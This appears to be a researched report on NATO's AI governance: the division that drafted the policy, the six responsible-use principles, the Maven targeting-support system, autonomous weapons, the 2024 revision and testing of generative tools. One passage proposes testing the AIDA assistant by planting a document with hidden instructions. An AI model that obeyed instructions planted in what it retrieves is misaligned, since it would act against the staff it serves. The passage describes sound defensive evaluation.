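# NATO's Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber Division and the Alliance's AI strategy

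## The NATO division behind the AI strategy

The Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber Division (IHC) was the part of NATO's Brussels headquarters that prepared the Alliance's policy on artificial intelligence. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of 32 European and North American countries. Its defence ministers endorsed a first AI strategy in October 2021, with six principles for responsible use of the technology, and its leaders endorsed a revised version in July 2024. The division was originally called Emerging Security Challenges and had become IHC by January 2024. It became Cyber and Digital Transformation (CDT) in a 2025 reorganisation that also redistributed tasks between divisions and moved part of the technology work elsewhere.

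### Who drafts and who decides

The division belongs to the International Staff, the civilian officials who prepare policy for the member states, or Allies. According to NATO's *International Staff officials*, the staff supports the North Atlantic Council and its committees, and in March 2026 it had six divisions, each under an Assistant Secretary General. The Council is NATO's main political decision-making body, and every Ally has a seat on it. It decides by consensus, without voting, so any Ally can hold up a text by objecting.

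A policy therefore starts as a staff draft. NATO's *Officer, Responsible AI*, the division's early 2024 advertisement for an AI specialist, included among the duties writing policy documents and "food-for-thought papers" for committees and working with the national delegations. The delegates negotiate over the draft on behalf of their governments, and ministers or heads of government endorse the result. This process is slow. Giedrimas Jeglinskas, a former senior NATO official, told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that the need for approval from all 32 members feeds the bureaucracy, and guessed that NATO runs about three years behind events.

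NATO's documents distinguish the Allies from the *NATO Enterprise*, meaning NATO's own civil and military bodies, commands and agencies. The Enterprise has some equipment of its own, including the AWACS radar aircraft and RQ-4D surveillance drones that NATO mentions in a guide for industry. It does not seek to own anything in space, where it relies on Allies, companies and partners. Most of the Alliance's forces and weapons belong to the Allies, and so does most of the AI that goes into them. AFCEA's *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* (2026) covers a speech in which Nathan Anderson, a digital policy adviser at the US Mission to NATO, counted "33 entities", the 32 Allies and the Enterprise, when explaining why a shared cloud is difficult to build.

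The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 places different expectations on the two groups (NATO, 2026). Enterprise bodies "shall strive" to achieve its objectives and apply its principles, which obliges them only to make an effort. Nations are "advised and strongly encouraged" to align with the objectives and principles, where appropriate. Alignment becomes mandatory when a nation joins the federated networks that NATO sets up for political-military consultation and for NATO-led operations. National systems must also meet NATO's interoperability standards if they serve forces under its supreme commander in Europe. These requirements do not apply to systems that a government keeps on its own networks and outside NATO's plans. NATO claims even less authority over industry, and in a strategy of July 2026 it calls industrial policy "a national prerogative" (NATO, 2026).

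### From Emerging Security Challenges to IHC

NATO created the Emerging Security Challenges Division in 2010 to handle newer kinds of threat. ICCT's *David van Weel*, a profile of the Dutch official who led the division in the early 2020s, lists its portfolio as cyber and hybrid threats, terrorism, energy security, data policy and emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The division also ran the Science for Peace and Security Programme, through which NATO works with partner countries on civil science. Van Weel, a former naval officer, had advised the Dutch prime minister on foreign policy and defence from 2016 to 2020.

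The exact date of the first renaming is uncertain. NATO's *David van Weel*, a biography last updated on 4 January 2024, lists him as Assistant Secretary General for Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber (IHC), while the notice for the responsible-AI post, which closed that February, still presented IHC as a "new name". NATO explained in the notice that the work had outgrown the old name because cyber and energy tasks had expanded and the division had since taken on climate change, technological innovation, undersea infrastructure and AI. "Hybrid" usually means hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation. In the division's title, it also had to cover energy security, climate change and the protection of undersea cables and pipelines. The newer descriptions omit terrorism, which was prominent in the older profile.

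Two units inside IHC did most of its work on AI. The Data and Artificial Intelligence Policy Unit led work on the responsible use of data and AI, and supported the Review Board, which NATO established in October 2022 to put the six principles into practice. The Innovation Unit dealt with new technologies more generally. According to NATO's *Officer, Innovation Unit*, it was meant to explain the risks and opportunities of these technologies to the Alliance and to remove policy and process obstacles to adopting them.

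Nikos Loutas's career illustrates how close the two lines of work were. He headed the Data and AI Policy Unit, according to an earlier Warsaw Security Forum profile, *Nikos Loutas*. By 2025 he was IHC's director for innovation, responsible for developing policy on emerging technologies "including AI", according to a later Forum profile with the same title. So until the reorganisation, a single division handled AI policy, innovation policy and support for the Review Board.

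Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe took over from van Weel in September 2024. He is a Danish diplomat who had spent the previous five years as the top foreign affairs official in the prime minister's office.

### The 2025 reorganisation

Mark Rutte, a former Dutch prime minister, became NATO's Secretary General in October 2024 and soon began to reorganize the headquarters. According to *Rutte is cutting jobs at NATO*, a summary by the Ukrainian agency UNN of a June 2025 Politico report, he planned to reduce the International Staff from eight divisions to six. He would close Public Diplomacy, which served as the press office, and Executive Management, which handled personnel, and move most of their functions to other divisions. The plan would cut dozens of posts from an International Staff of about 1,500.

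IHC became CDT, with a different composition, around September 2025. That month, a Spanish general became CDT's deputy head and its senior military officer, according to NATO's *Brigadier General Miguel Ángel Guil García*. He had previously run the NATO Digital Staff, a separate body that IHC's AI officers had been expected to work with. CDT is a joint civilian and military division. NATO's *Officer, Defensive Cyberspace Operations* lists its three directorates as Strategy and Policy, Capability Development and Plans, and Readiness and Operations. It is more operational than IHC, which mostly developed policy and ran cooperation programmes.

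"Innovation" is no longer in the division's title and now appears in that of the Defence Industry, Innovation and Armaments Division (D2IA). LRT also reported that climate and energy security would move from IHC to the Defence Policy and Planning Division. Energy security moved only in part, if at all. NATO's *Officer, Standards Engineering*, a 2026 post description, still lists energy security and critical undersea infrastructure under CDT's work against hybrid actions. It does not list climate there.

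People who know the headquarters disagree about Rutte's motives. The official reason is efficiency. A senior NATO official told Politico that the reorganisation would "optimize" the headquarters' activities and that the Allies had endorsed it. Darius Jauniškis, Lithuania's ambassador to NATO, gave LRT a similar explanation, describing an energetic new Secretary General facing a massive structure. Gerlinde Niehus, who worked at NATO for more than 25 years, sees the reorganisation as an attempt to please President Donald Trump, modelled on DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive in Washington. Niehus points to the planned break-up of a team that countered Russian propaganda, soon after the US State Department closed a similar office. LRT adds that NATO had already begun replacing "climate" with "operational environment" in some documents.

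Both accounts could be true. The Brussels scholar Alexander Mattelaer told Politico that the cuts were largely symbolic and would free little money. He said Rutte seemed to have made them in close cooperation with the United States, and that efficiency was part of Rutte's pitch to Trump and the other Allies. Jeglinskas sees nothing wrong with following Washington's lead here, and doubts only that moving people between divisions makes an organisation faster. Neither side lists AI among the areas that lost out, but the reform did split the AI work between divisions.

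### Who holds AI policy now

Responsibility for AI appears to have stayed with the old division. NATO's guide for industry assigns CDT "all efforts in promoting" AI, data, cloud, networks and communications. CDT also steers digital standards through the Digital Policy Committee, where Allies keep the Alliance Digital Strategy up to date. That strategy calls for wide use of AI in NATO's digital services, with consideration for the agreed principles.

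Policy on emerging technologies as a group has moved from IHC to D2IA. NATO's *Officer, Innovation and Technology Adoption*, a vacancy notice from February 2026, describes D2IA's Innovation Directorate as responsible for NATO's innovation agenda and for understanding what these technologies mean for policy and capabilities. The wording closely follows the description of IHC's former Innovation Unit. By June 2026, Claudio Palestini, the head of innovation and technology adoption, was speaking publicly as a D2IA official (AFCEA, *NATO Prioritizes Rapid Procurement, Industry Collaboration*, 2026).

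Since AI is on NATO's list of emerging technologies, the two remits overlap on paper. NATO's current biography of CDT's head, *Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe*, still describes him as the Secretary General's primary adviser on "maintaining NATO's innovative edge". This is weak evidence that innovation remains with him, because the same phrase was in van Weel's biography and may be left over from before the reform. A better sign of shared work is a joint recruitment in 2026 for three posts, two in D2IA and one in CDT. NATO planned to choose the candidates before deciding which division each would join.

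No public source names the headquarters division that now serves the Review Board. In a vacancy notice from August 2026, NATO describes Allied Command Transformation, the command that leads its military modernisation, as "co-lead" for the Board, but doesn't identify the other lead. CDT is the most likely candidate because it has the data and AI portfolio that IHC's policy unit used to hold. But this is an inference, and a division can promote AI without overseeing the rules for its use.

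### Emerging and disruptive technologies

The AI strategy grew out of a wider policy on what NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs). NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* traces it to December 2019, when leaders agreed a roadmap covering seven areas:

- data
- artificial intelligence
- autonomy
- quantum technologies
- biotechnology and human enhancement
- hypersonic technologies
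- space

In February 2021 defence ministers endorsed the overarching strategy, *Foster and Protect*. It aims to foster dual-use technologies, which have both commercial and military uses, by developing and adopting them coherently across the Alliance. It also aims to protect against hostile actors who might use these technologies against the Allies or interfere with the companies and research communities that produce them. These aims can conflict, because the openness that helps a young company find customers and investors also exposes it to unwelcome ones.

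The list has changed twice, but AI has been on it throughout. In February 2022 ministers added novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion, bringing the total to nine areas. A year later they added next-generation communications networks and dropped data, because they considered it part of NATO's ordinary work by then.

To carry out *Foster and Protect*, NATO also needed institutions that could deal with small technology companies, which rarely sell to armed forces. A group of 12 outside experts, appointed by the Secretary General in July 2020, recommended a network of innovation centres and new ways of financing companies. In June 2021 NATO's leaders agreed to create two bodies along those lines. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) sets competitive challenges for start-ups and other innovators with dual-use technologies, and supports the winners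 through accelerator sites and test centres across the Alliance. The NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund, invests in such companies. Membership of the Fund is voluntary, and 24 of the 32 Allies have joined. IHC's Innovation Unit helped to establish both bodies, and van Weel was the Secretary General's liaison officer to DIANA and NATO's observer on the Fund's board.

NATO has since written plans for the individual technologies, though not all of them have a public version. AI was the first to get its own strategy, eight months after *Foster and Protect*. An implementation plan for autonomy followed in October 2022, then strategies for quantum technologies in November 2023 and for biotechnology and human enhancement in April 2024. On 18 November 2026, NATO (2026) released the latest, its first Alliance-wide strategy for next-generation communication networks, including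 5G, 6G and satellite links, which it expects to improve "AI-based command and situational awareness".

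## The 2021 strategy and its six principles

NATO (2021) released only a summary of the October 2021 strategy, so the defence ministers who endorsed it may have agreed on details that are not public.

The strategy has four aims. NATO and the Allies want to lead by example in using military AI responsibly, speed up its adoption while making their systems work together, protect their own AI and their ability to innovate, and guard against malicious use of AI by states and other groups. Responsible use and fast adoption can conflict because checks take time.

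### What kind of commitment it is

The principles are a political commitment that formally applies to NATO and all the Allies. In the strategy's summary, they commit to ensuring that the AI applications they develop or consider for deployment follow all six principles at the various stages of their life cycles. This covers every type of application, from spare-parts forecasting to targeting aids.

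However, the summary describes the principles as a "baseline" for the Allies, some of which already have their own. The principles "do not affect or supersede" existing national and international obligations, so a government with stricter rules keeps them, and no government can use the principles to avoid its treaty obligations. The summary contains no penalty, reporting duty or deadline for an Ally that falls short.

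The strategy commits NATO, but not the Allies, to carrying out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. Nearby sentences name "Allies and NATO" together, so the omission is probably deliberate.

### The principles one by one

*Lawfulness* means developing and using AI in accordance with national and international law, including human rights law and international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, "as applicable". The qualifier matters because the Allies have different obligations. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the European Allies but not the United States or Canada, and the United States has never ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets out detailed rules on targeting. The Council of Europe's new AI convention doesn't remove these differences because it excludes defence, as the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council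 of Europe notes, although humanitarian and human rights law still bind states that use AI in war. An unlawful strike or unlawful surveillance that relied on AI would be evidence of a breach, but such conduct would be illegal even without the principle.

*Responsibility and accountability* calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. Responsibility is the duty to make a decision, while accountability is having to answer for its result afterwards. The wording does not specify how senior that person must be, how long they must examine an output, or whether one officer can answer for thousands of outputs a day. A breach would be evident if an investigation could not establish who made a decision, or if logs showed officers approving recommendations faster than anyone could read them.

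Under *explainability and traceability*, a system is explainable if a person can understand why it produced a particular output, and traceable if records show which data and software version produced it, how the system was tested and who approved it. A system can have one property without the other. For example, an image classifier may have perfect records even though nobody can tell why it marked one truck as a missile launcher, and a chatbot may give a fluent reason for its answer that no record supports. NATO requires applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with verification and validation by NATO or by nations. It does not specify who must understand them, and an operator, a commander and a war crimes investigator need different information. Missing records would be good evidence of a breach of traceability, but a breach of explainability is harder to prove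 because the standard depends on the audience.

*Reliability* is the most concrete of the six. Each application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and must be tested for safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life. NATO sets no pass mark, such as a maximum error rate. But an inspector could identify some breaches from paperwork alone, such as a system that has no written use case, has no test results, or is used outside the conditions in which it was tested.

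*Governability* requires that users be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" if a system behaves in unintended ways. It differs from reliability, which concerns how well the system works. A missile-warning system that is almost never wrong but that nobody can override is reliable but not governable. The principle also requires "appropriate human-machine interaction", which could mean anything from approving every action to watching a screen. The clearest evidence of a breach would be an incident in which operators could not detect a fault, or detected it but could not stop the system.

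*Bias mitigation* requires "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets. Elsewhere in the summary, NATO mentions bias based on traits such as gender and ethnicity. For example, a classifier trained mostly on pictures from one region might mistake civilians in another region for fighters because of their clothing. The principle requires an effort to reduce bias, so making no attempt to look for it would prove a breach, but discovering a bias would not.

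### What NATO added to the American list

Much of the text comes from the US Defense Department's AI principles, and several phrases match almost word for word. The department adopted its five principles in February 2020, after an advisory board had spent 15 months consulting industry, academics and the public, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon was then preparing to accelerate its use of AI on the battlefield, Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported.

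| NATO, 2021 | United States, 2020 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | No equivalent | New as a separate principle |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | The US version puts the duty on "DoD personnel"; NATO's names no group but adds accountability |
| Explainability and traceability | Traceable | NATO adds verification and validation, but omits "auditable" methods and design documentation |
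| Reliability | Reliable | NATO adds certification, and replaces "effectiveness" with "robustness" |
| Governability | Governable | NATO adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| Bias mitigation | Equitable | NATO mentions data sets as well as applications |

Lawfulness is the largest addition, although the Department had presented its own principles as building on an existing framework that included the US Constitution and the law of war. A single country's armed forces can take such a framework for granted, but NATO has more reason to state lawfulness as a principle because its members have signed different treaties.

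NATO's version is weaker than the American one in two places. The American text requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and to be able to audit its methods. NATO put explainability in the title but left out the references to personnel and auditing. The American text also requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, while NATO gives these only as examples of steps users might take.

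### A worked example: Maven Smart System NATO

Maven Smart System NATO is a good test of the principles because it belongs to the NATO Enterprise, so national exceptions do not apply. Palantir, an American software company, built Maven. The system combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors to give officers a picture of the battlefield and speed up their decisions.

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) finalised the purchase of Palantir's Maven system on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the command that runs NATO's military operations. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the system uses a range of AI, including large language models, to support targeting, planning and the merging of intelligence. The purchase took six months. A representative of the command's headquarters told Janes that the Allies had agreed to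 buy from Palantir without a competition. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) pointed out that American commands around the world were already using Maven heavily.

NATO staff then used Maven in an exercise, Steadfast Duel 2025. The Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's training centre in Norway, described the exercise as a crucial step towards full capability, which Maven reached on 22 June 2026. In *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal relayed a report in *The Times* that NATO uses Maven to track Russian troops, analyse intelligence and plan operations. None of these accounts describes a NATO strike.

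The lawfulness principle would matter most if that changed. If a NATO headquarters used Maven to propose a target and an Ally's aircraft attacked it, that Ally's legal obligations would apply to the strike. States that have joined the 1977 protocol must also review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are legal, but lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers software that only supports decisions. The public record contains no legal review of Maven by NATO.

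On responsibility, NATO officers describe Maven as a system that helps people decide. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs Task Force Maven, the team introducing the system, promotes it as a way for humans and machines to decide together. One concern is that speed leaves the human with little to do. Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, cites the academic Jessica Dorsey on the American use of Maven against Iran. Dorsey counted 5,000 targets hit in 96 hours, or about 70 seconds to verify each one.

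The arithmetic is right, but the result is the pace of the whole campaign. Many teams can work at once, and planners may have checked targets days earlier, so the time spent on each target could have been much longer. These were also American operations, not NATO's. Still, the figure shows why "appropriate levels of judgment" needs a definition. NATO has not published a minimum review time for Maven's outputs or identified who would be responsible for a mistake.

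Explainability and traceability become harder as Maven grows. David calls it an "open and extensible platform" in an announcement by NATO DIANA, the Alliance's start-up accelerator. DIANA has selected companies to build AI tools for NATO's operational planning. To trace an output, staff would need to know which company's tool produced it, in which version and from which data. Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO deputy commander, told Janes in March 2026 that the Alliance had to be careful about "pouring data in and pulling data out". Public sources do not show what records Maven keeps, or whether an officer can see the evidence behind a recommendation.

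The public record on reliability is fuller and less favourable to NATO. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that Maven met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements and gained security accreditation for classified networks. David said this authorised its use "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". That is hard to reconcile with "explicit, well-defined use cases", unless NATO has a more detailed list that it has not published. Security accreditation also concerns data protection, so it does not establish how often the system misidentifies a vehicle.

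NATO's main argument for Maven's reliability in 2025 was that other users had experience with it. The headquarters representative told Janes that it was "active and proven" in nine NATO nations. NATO also planned to demonstrate it at an interoperability exercise, but a demonstration is weaker evidence than a test. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called the six-month purchase "insane by defence standards", because buying, certifying and deploying software typically takes years, by which time it is out of date. Buying quickly therefore has a real benefit. The speed of the purchase does not show that NATO skipped any tests, but NATO has published no test results. A year after the purchase, Morley said that NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

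Governability became a public issue in October 2026, after restrictions on Ukraine's use of an American satellite service raised fears that Washington could cut off European forces. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, said neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off and that customers have full operational control. Mosley has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if true, his assurance mainly addresses whether outsiders can shut Maven off, while governability requires that NATO's own staff can notice when it behaves in unintended ways and disengage it. Full control by the customer would make that possible, but public sources do not describe how staff would detect a fault or what they would use instead of Maven.

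None of the six principles covers dependence on a supplier, the objection that has mattered most to some governments. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, citing concern about relying on an American company. The head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers decide whether Palantir staff take part. Poland, by contrast, signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). NATO's principles are only a baseline for that national system.

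There is no public record of how NATO applied its bias mitigation principle to Maven. NATO has not disclosed what data trained Maven's models or whether anyone tested them for different error rates across regions or groups of people. It also has not published the risk assessment that it promised in 2021 to carry out before deploying AI. NATO may well have done this work without publishing it, since much of it would be classified, but outsiders cannot check.

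### Autonomous weapons

Maven leaves the decision to attack with people, unlike lethal autonomous weapons. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2023) uses the Red Cross definition of these weapons as ones that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

The 2021 principles do not ban such weapons. For example, an officer might send a drone to patrol an area for two hours and attack any enemy radar it finds. The officer could bear the "clear human responsibility" that the principles require. Tests against radars in similar terrain could satisfy the reliability principle, and a radio command to abort could satisfy the governability principle. The principles do not require a human to approve each strike. A government that wanted such a rule could derive it from the phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction",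 but another government could read the phrase as allowing an officer only to supervise.

A drone that loses its radio link is a hard case for governability. Nobody could then recall it, which looks like a breach, but a designer might answer that the drone disengages by itself when its sensors detect a fault. That might be enough, because the principle requires the "ability to take steps" without specifying that a person must take them.

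A year later NATO addressed these weapons directly in its Autonomy Implementation Plan. In the public summary, NATO confirms that all six principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI. It also commits to align with guiding principles that the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in 2019. Under the 2019 principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and the Convention is an appropriate place to deal with them. The plan does not ban these weapons or set a rule for approving strikes. One of its goals is for Allies to be able to "effectively manage different levels of autonomy", which assumes that they will use some autonomy.

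The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, made up of legislators from member countries, called for an international convention in Resolution 495. Unlike the principles, a convention would bind the states that ratified it. But the Assembly is separate from NATO and cannot commit governments. Diplomacy has also been slow. *Artificial Intelligence*, a heise report on military AI talks in A Coruña, Spain, describes common norms as lagging behind systems already in service, including NATO's Maven.

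### The dispute over loose wording

Critics objected to the text within weeks. Kaushik (2021), in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, argued that phrases such as "appropriate levels" and "appropriately understandable" needed explaining, and that the summary did not mention autonomous weapons. Kaushik also asked whether an Ally could count as one of the "state actors" whose malicious use of AI the strategy warns about, citing Turkey's use of drones in Libya. Whether those drones chose their own targets is disputed, but the summary has no procedure for dealing with any Ally that breaks the principles.

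The Autonomy Implementation Plan later at least partly addressed the complaint about autonomous weapons, but the complaint about vague terms still applies. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" qualifies the amount of judgment, the degree of understanding and the role of the human operator, and a dispute after an accident would depend on these points.

The argument for the wording is that even a low shared minimum is worth having. All of NATO's members, then thirty and now thirty-two, had to agree on the text in 2021. They differed in their laws, their armed forces and their views on autonomous weapons, and any one of them could have blocked a stricter version. NATO presents the principles as a way to give Allies enough coherence for their systems to work together, and as a foundation for more detailed practices. A common vocabulary also helps in smaller ways, such as when an Ally that receives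 software from another asks for its use cases and test results and can cite a text that both have endorsed.

This defence is convincing for the Allies' own forces but weaker for the Enterprise, where NATO could define the same terms more strictly without asking any country to change its national rules. For example, NATO could set a review time for Maven's targeting outputs or publish a list of approved uses. The Allies would still have to agree, but only on rules for their shared headquarters.

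## The 2024 revision and the push for faster adoption

The 2021 strategy came out about a year before ChatGPT, and NATO soon decided to update it. *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (Gosselin-Malo, 2023) reported the plan that November and quoted a NATO official as saying, "We will need AI to defend ourselves." NATO leaders endorsed the revision at their Washington summit in July 2024. NATO released only a summary, as it had in 2021, and does not appear to have published a fuller text since.

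### What stayed and what changed

The 2024 revision keeps the four aims with small edits. NATO now wants to protect and monitor its AI technologies and also manage their risks. The second aim calls for the "delivery" of AI use cases, where the 2021 text mentioned only proposals. The fourth aim now concerns "adversarial use" of AI instead of malicious use by state and non-state actors. This makes it harder to argue, as Kaushik had, that the warning might cover an Ally, because an adversary is normally outside the Alliance.

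The revision lists the six principles by name and does not change them. It does not restate their definitions, so the 2021 wording still applies, including its repeated use of the qualifier "appropriate".

The bigger change is to the desired outcomes, the results NATO wants from the strategy. There were six in 2021 and now there are nine, though NATO does not mark which are new.

| Desired outcome, 2024 | Where it applies |
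|---|---|
| More AI use cases and specific requirements | NATO Enterprise |
| Measurable steps to integrate AI into military capabilities | Allies, through defence planning |
| A workforce ready for AI | Whole Alliance |
| Standards, assessment templates and review processes for responsible adoption | Whole Alliance |
| Better understanding of AI, including its use by adversaries | Whole Alliance |
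| Key elements of a testing landscape | Whole Alliance |
| Growing interoperability between all AI systems | Whole Alliance |
| A larger contribution to international norms and standards | Alliance, with partners, industry and academia |
| Measures for the convergence of AI with other emerging technologies | Not specified |

The Enterprise's use cases must adhere to the principles. The outcome on the Allies' own capabilities calls for measurable steps but does not mention the principles. The 2021 strategy still commits Allies to them, but NATO has promised to measure only whether national forces adopt AI, not how responsibly they do so.

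### Defence planning, testing and interoperability

The NATO Defence Planning Process is a cycle, normally of four years, in which the Allies agree what forces the Alliance needs, divide them into targets for each country and review each country's progress. It is the revision's strongest means of speeding up adoption. A country cannot veto its own targets if all the others support them, which is an exception to NATO's usual consensus rule. A government that misses a target faces criticism from the other Allies but no formal penalty. Most targets are classified, so outsiders cannot see what any country has promised on AI.

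Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) checks that a system works as intended and suits its use. The 2021 strategy asked NATO test centres to develop best practices. The revision calls for Alliance-wide TEVV that draws on the test centres affiliated with DIANA. These centres should be able to determine whether an application is safe and complies with the principles under varied technical and operational conditions. A small Ally without its own laboratory could then use another country's, and several buyers could rely on the same results.

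The revision does not require anyone to use the centres. NATO plans a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certification, but admits that it first needs to know more about which services and skilled testers exist. DIANA's centres also mainly serve the young companies in its programme, so a large supplier's product might not be tested there.

Interoperability is more demanding for AI than for radios or ammunition. If one Ally's software labels an object "tank, 80%" and another's labels it "armoured vehicle, high confidence", a headquarters combining the two needs common labels and needs to know how often each program is right when it reports that level of confidence. Shared test results would help with this. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and allied defence* notes that the European Union complicates matters by developing its own governance and testing frameworks for defence AI. The paper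 considers unmanaged divergence between the EU and NATO approaches more dangerous than competition between them. The twenty-three countries that belong to both organisations could end up testing the same system twice.

### The new concerns

Generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and audio, is the main reason for the revision. NATO says the output is increasingly indistinguishable from human work and available in almost unlimited volume, which makes the technology useful to both staff officers and propagandists. NATO warns that AI-enabled disinformation might affect elections, divide the Alliance and demoralise its armed forces in a conflict. The warning also covers "gendered narratives" and technology-enabled gender-based violence, which could include fake sexual images meant to drive a woman out of politics or the army.

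None of the nine outcomes deals specifically with disinformation, although monitoring how adversaries use AI would cover part of the problem. NATO says only that two other concerns, the possible shortage of good public data for training models and the energy that large models consume, "merit NATO's attention". It does not propose what to do about either.

One principle in the 2021 strategy calls for steps to minimise unintended bias. The revision goes further and says that AI systems require data "which does not include unintended bias". No large data set could meet that standard if it were taken literally. The wording probably expresses a hope, since NATO does not present it as a change to the principle.

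NATO also says that responsible adoption should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI", almost certainly the US-sponsored resolution of March 2024. That resolution covers only non-military AI, so it adds little to the rules for weapons or targeting software.

### General-purpose models and the reliability principle

The reliability principle requires "explicit, well-defined use cases", which are easy to specify for a program that finds aircraft in satellite pictures. A foundation model has no such list of uses because it is trained on broad data to perform many tasks, such as translating a report, writing software and proposing a plan of attack. In the revision, NATO distinguishes these models from narrow AI but sets no separate test for them. NATO also says it is "vital" to use generative AI and similar technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible".

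These two demands are compatible if NATO tests each application and not just the underlying model. The principle's wording supports this reading, because it applies to AI applications. One example is AIDA, an assistant that NATO Allied Command Transformation says runs on NATO's classified network. AIDA retrieves passages from a collection of hundreds of thousands of files, then uses them to write an answer with citations.

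If NATO defined AIDA's use case as answering staff questions from NATO documents, testers could write 500 questions, including 100 that the documents cannot answer. They would count how often AIDA was correct, how often the cited passage supported the answer, and how often AIDA reported that it had found nothing. They could also plant a document containing hidden instructions to see whether AIDA followed them. NATO could then approve the tool for this use alone and require a new test before anyone used the same model to draft orders.

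A chat window accepts any request, so a written use case does not prevent officers from using it for other purposes. An officer who starts by looking up a fuel regulation can go on to ask which of two bridges to attack. Filters and regular checks of the logs would catch some of these requests.

The tests also cover only a tiny sample of possible questions. If a tool made no errors in 500 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. The command expects AI FELIX, another of its tools, to support more than 20,000 users. If that many people each asked ten questions a day, a 0.6% error rate would mean 1,200 wrong answers daily. The 0.6% limit also holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones, which becomes less likely as people find new uses for a tool.

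Model updates also complicate testing, because results for one version may not hold for the next. An organisation with 20 applications built on a model that changes four times a year would need 80 rounds of testing a year. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, are even harder to test because their operators can define an agent's goal in advance but not every step it will take.

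A workable compromise would be to test each general-purpose model once for dangerous behaviour, share the results among the Allies, then run shorter tests for each use and monitor the model in service. The planned testing landscape could support such a scheme, but NATO has not publicly described one.

### Deadlines and the 2026 Digital Strategy

Since the revision, NATO has put more emphasis on speed. At their June 2025 summit in The Hague, leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which the Allies and NATO should generally adopt new technological products within 24 months. The limit applies to technology in general and is a political commitment that does not change national procurement laws.

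For AI software, 24 months is not very demanding. Maven Smart System NATO took about 21 months from the start of the purchase to full capability. Two years is also long for a general-purpose model, which its developer will probably have replaced more than once by then. The deadline matters more for hardware, which armed forces often take many years to buy. In July 2026 NATO followed the plan with an Innovation Scale-Up Package. The name suggests that the concern had moved from adopting a first product to adopting it widely.

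The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 refers to the principles in weaker terms than the 2024 revision did. Under the 2024 revision, adoption was to be "in accordance with" the principles. The Digital Strategy says NATO wants to promote and accelerate wide use of AI in its digital services "with consideration for" them, which is weaker because an official can consider a principle and then decide against it. The new wording does not repeal the 2021 commitment, and it may just be loose drafting, since the same strategy also lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among its priorities.

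The indicators NATO plans to track are evidence of its priorities. They include gains in operational effectiveness from AI, the share of missions that use cloud services, and the integration of security and privacy controls. None of the published indicators measures compliance with the six principles, although NATO says it will define more indicators in later plans.

The strategy also makes retesting more important. NATO prefers to obtain digital capabilities as services from industry or Allies, and would build its own only as a last resort. Under a service contract, the supplier usually maintains the software and may change the model behind it. NATO would have to insist on notice of each change to keep its test results current.

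NATO says it is making the rules mandatory for Allies on its federated networks to have interoperable forces available from the outset, so the requirement probably concerns data formats and network security. Read literally, the mandatory rules would also include the sentence on AI and the principles, but the requirement is unlikely to let NATO inspect how a country tested its own targeting software.

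### Frontier models in late 2026

NATO's clearest use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, is in cyber defence. NCIA, the agency that bought Maven, gives NATO's core institutions access to the cybersecurity models of the American company OpenAI. Access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, according to *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026). The institutions use the models for work such as reviewing code, investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes.

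OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. This peak figure counts both the text the models read and the text they write. Software that checks code may read the same files many times, so the total indicates heavy use but not how many flaws NATO found. NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said wider adoption would help the agency understand its consumption and costs and compare competing products.

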